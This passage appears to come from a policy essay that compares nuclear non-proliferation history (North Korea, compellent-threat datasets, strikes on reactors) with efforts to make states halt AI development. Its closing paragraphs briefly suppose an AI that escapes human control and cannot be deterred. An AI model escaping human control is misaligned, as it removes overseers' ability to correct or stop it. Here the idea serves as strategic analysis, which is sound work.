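The bargain had also disappointed North Korea. Construction of the promised reactors was years behind schedule, and in January 2002 President George W. Bush placed the country in an "axis of evil" with Iran and Iraq. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and restarted its reactor. When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, North Korea publicly concluded that only a powerful deterrent could protect a country from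 attack. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

The United States again allowed a rival to reach the level it feared. The retaliation that had deterred an attack in 1994 was still possible in 2003, and by then the United States had committed much of its army to Iraq. North Korea's case therefore supports the doubts about whether a cautious state would attack a target capable of devastating retaliation. It also shows that a threat combined with an offer the target wants can help to produce a limit for several years, even if the cautious state might never carry out the threat.

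### Larger samples

Four cases are too few to show how often threats work. The political scientist Todd Sechser built a dataset of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state threatened force openly or by implication. The target met the demands in 87 of them, or about 41 percent. Downes found a slightly lower success rate, 35 percent, across five studies.

States usually made these threats against much weaker opponents, so it is surprising that so many failed. Sechser suggests that the threatening state's strength can itself be a reason for failure. A weak state that gives in to a powerful neighbour may invite more demands, so it has reason to resist the first one even if resisting does it great harm. Much the same fear makes a bolder state doubt that it will be safe if it stops at 70. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later found that nuclear-armed states had no better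 record with compellent threats than other states did.

The dataset leaves out some of the most successful threats, because a state that expects a threat may comply before anyone makes it. It also leaves out cases in which a state expected a threat to fail and kept quiet, as Washington did with China. Most of the threats it includes concerned matters such as territory rather than weapons programmes, so the 41 percent success rate is a poor estimate of the odds that a demand to halt AI research would succeed.

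Attacks on nuclear facilities are rarer than compellent threats. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen on states without nuclear weapons since 1941. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, adds occasions on which a state seriously considered an attack, so that restraint counts as evidence too. In the published version, which covers 1941 to 2000, they found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when three things were true of the target:

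- it had fought the potential attacker before;
- it was highly autocratic;
- its foreign policy interests differed sharply from the attacker's.

All three concern the owner of the programme rather than the technology. If the same holds for AI, a cautious state that would attack an enemy's programme may tolerate a similar one in a friendly state. An enemy that noticed this would have reason to suspect that the cautious state was trying to contain it.

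In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examine attacks on nuclear facilities in war and peacetime, and find that some delayed proliferation, though the benefits were limited. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 is probably the best case for attacking. Chellaney says it delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them, but nobody has publicly identified a replacement reactor, and civil war began in Syria four years later. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, warns that an attack can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, especially when the target already has advanced nuclear capabilities. Attacking an AI project would carry a similar danger if its researchers already knew how to rebuild what they had lost.

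Attacks are also hard to time. Bas and Coe model a state that can only partly observe a rival's nuclear programme. Without a deal, the state waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. The rival may then complete its bomb unexpectedly, or the state may overestimate the programme's progress and start a mistaken war. Sobek, Foster and Robison similarly find that, across many countries, the risk of armed conflict rises as a programme gets closer to a weapon. A cautious state watching an AI project might also delay an attack until the danger seemed imminent.

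### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Iraq, Iran and North Korea were all far weaker than the United States, and none had tested a nuclear weapon when it first faced attack or the threat of one. China was also weaker in 1964. But if the United States and China threatened each other over AI, each could destroy the other's cities. The nearest precedent came in August 1969, during border fighting between the Soviet Union and China. Burr and Richelson report that the Soviet Union threatened action against China's nuclear capability, nearly five years after China's first test, but they leave open whether it meant to carry out the threat. China kept its weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack them.

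Uranium is also much easier to measure than AI. Inspectors could weigh Iran's stock and test its enrichment, so Netanyahu could state his limit in terms both governments understood. Even so, American analysts misidentified the material in China's bomb, and estimates of Osirak's output differed widely. Governments would have no comparable unit for judging an AI model, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

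A rapid intelligence recursion might also give governments only weeks to respond. By contrast, Israel openly attacked Iran more than a decade after publicly drawing its line, and American officials had almost two years to debate China's programme after Kennedy called for action. A government with so little time could skip the kind of talks that produced the limits of 1994 and 2015, or fail to decide at all.

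In each of these cases, the threatening state already had the weapon it wanted to deny its rival. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal, and Israel had an undeclared one. Saddam asked Jafar why Israel could develop nuclear weapons and Iraq could not. Since no threatening state offered to give up its own arsenal, these cases cannot show whether a halt by both sides would have worked better. In AI, the cautious state might not yet have built the system it feared, so it could still offer to stop at the same limit.

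A nuclear programme also gives its owner little reason to share its rival's fear. The United States and Israel worried mainly that a hostile government would use the bomb or rely on it to deter attack. Iraq could regard a bomb purely as protection, because an accident with one would not threaten humanity. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to how states act when they fear a rival's decisive advantage than when they fear losing control of AI. A less cautious state that came to believe its own AI might escape human control would have a reason to stop that Saddam Hussein did not have.

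A cautious state would find restraint harder over AI than over nuclear weapons. President Johnson could accept a Chinese bomb partly because American weapons would deter Mao from using it, and the United States has relied on deterrence against North Korea since 2006. Deterrence might not work on an AI that had escaped human control, so a government that expected such an AI might accept much greater risks to stop it.
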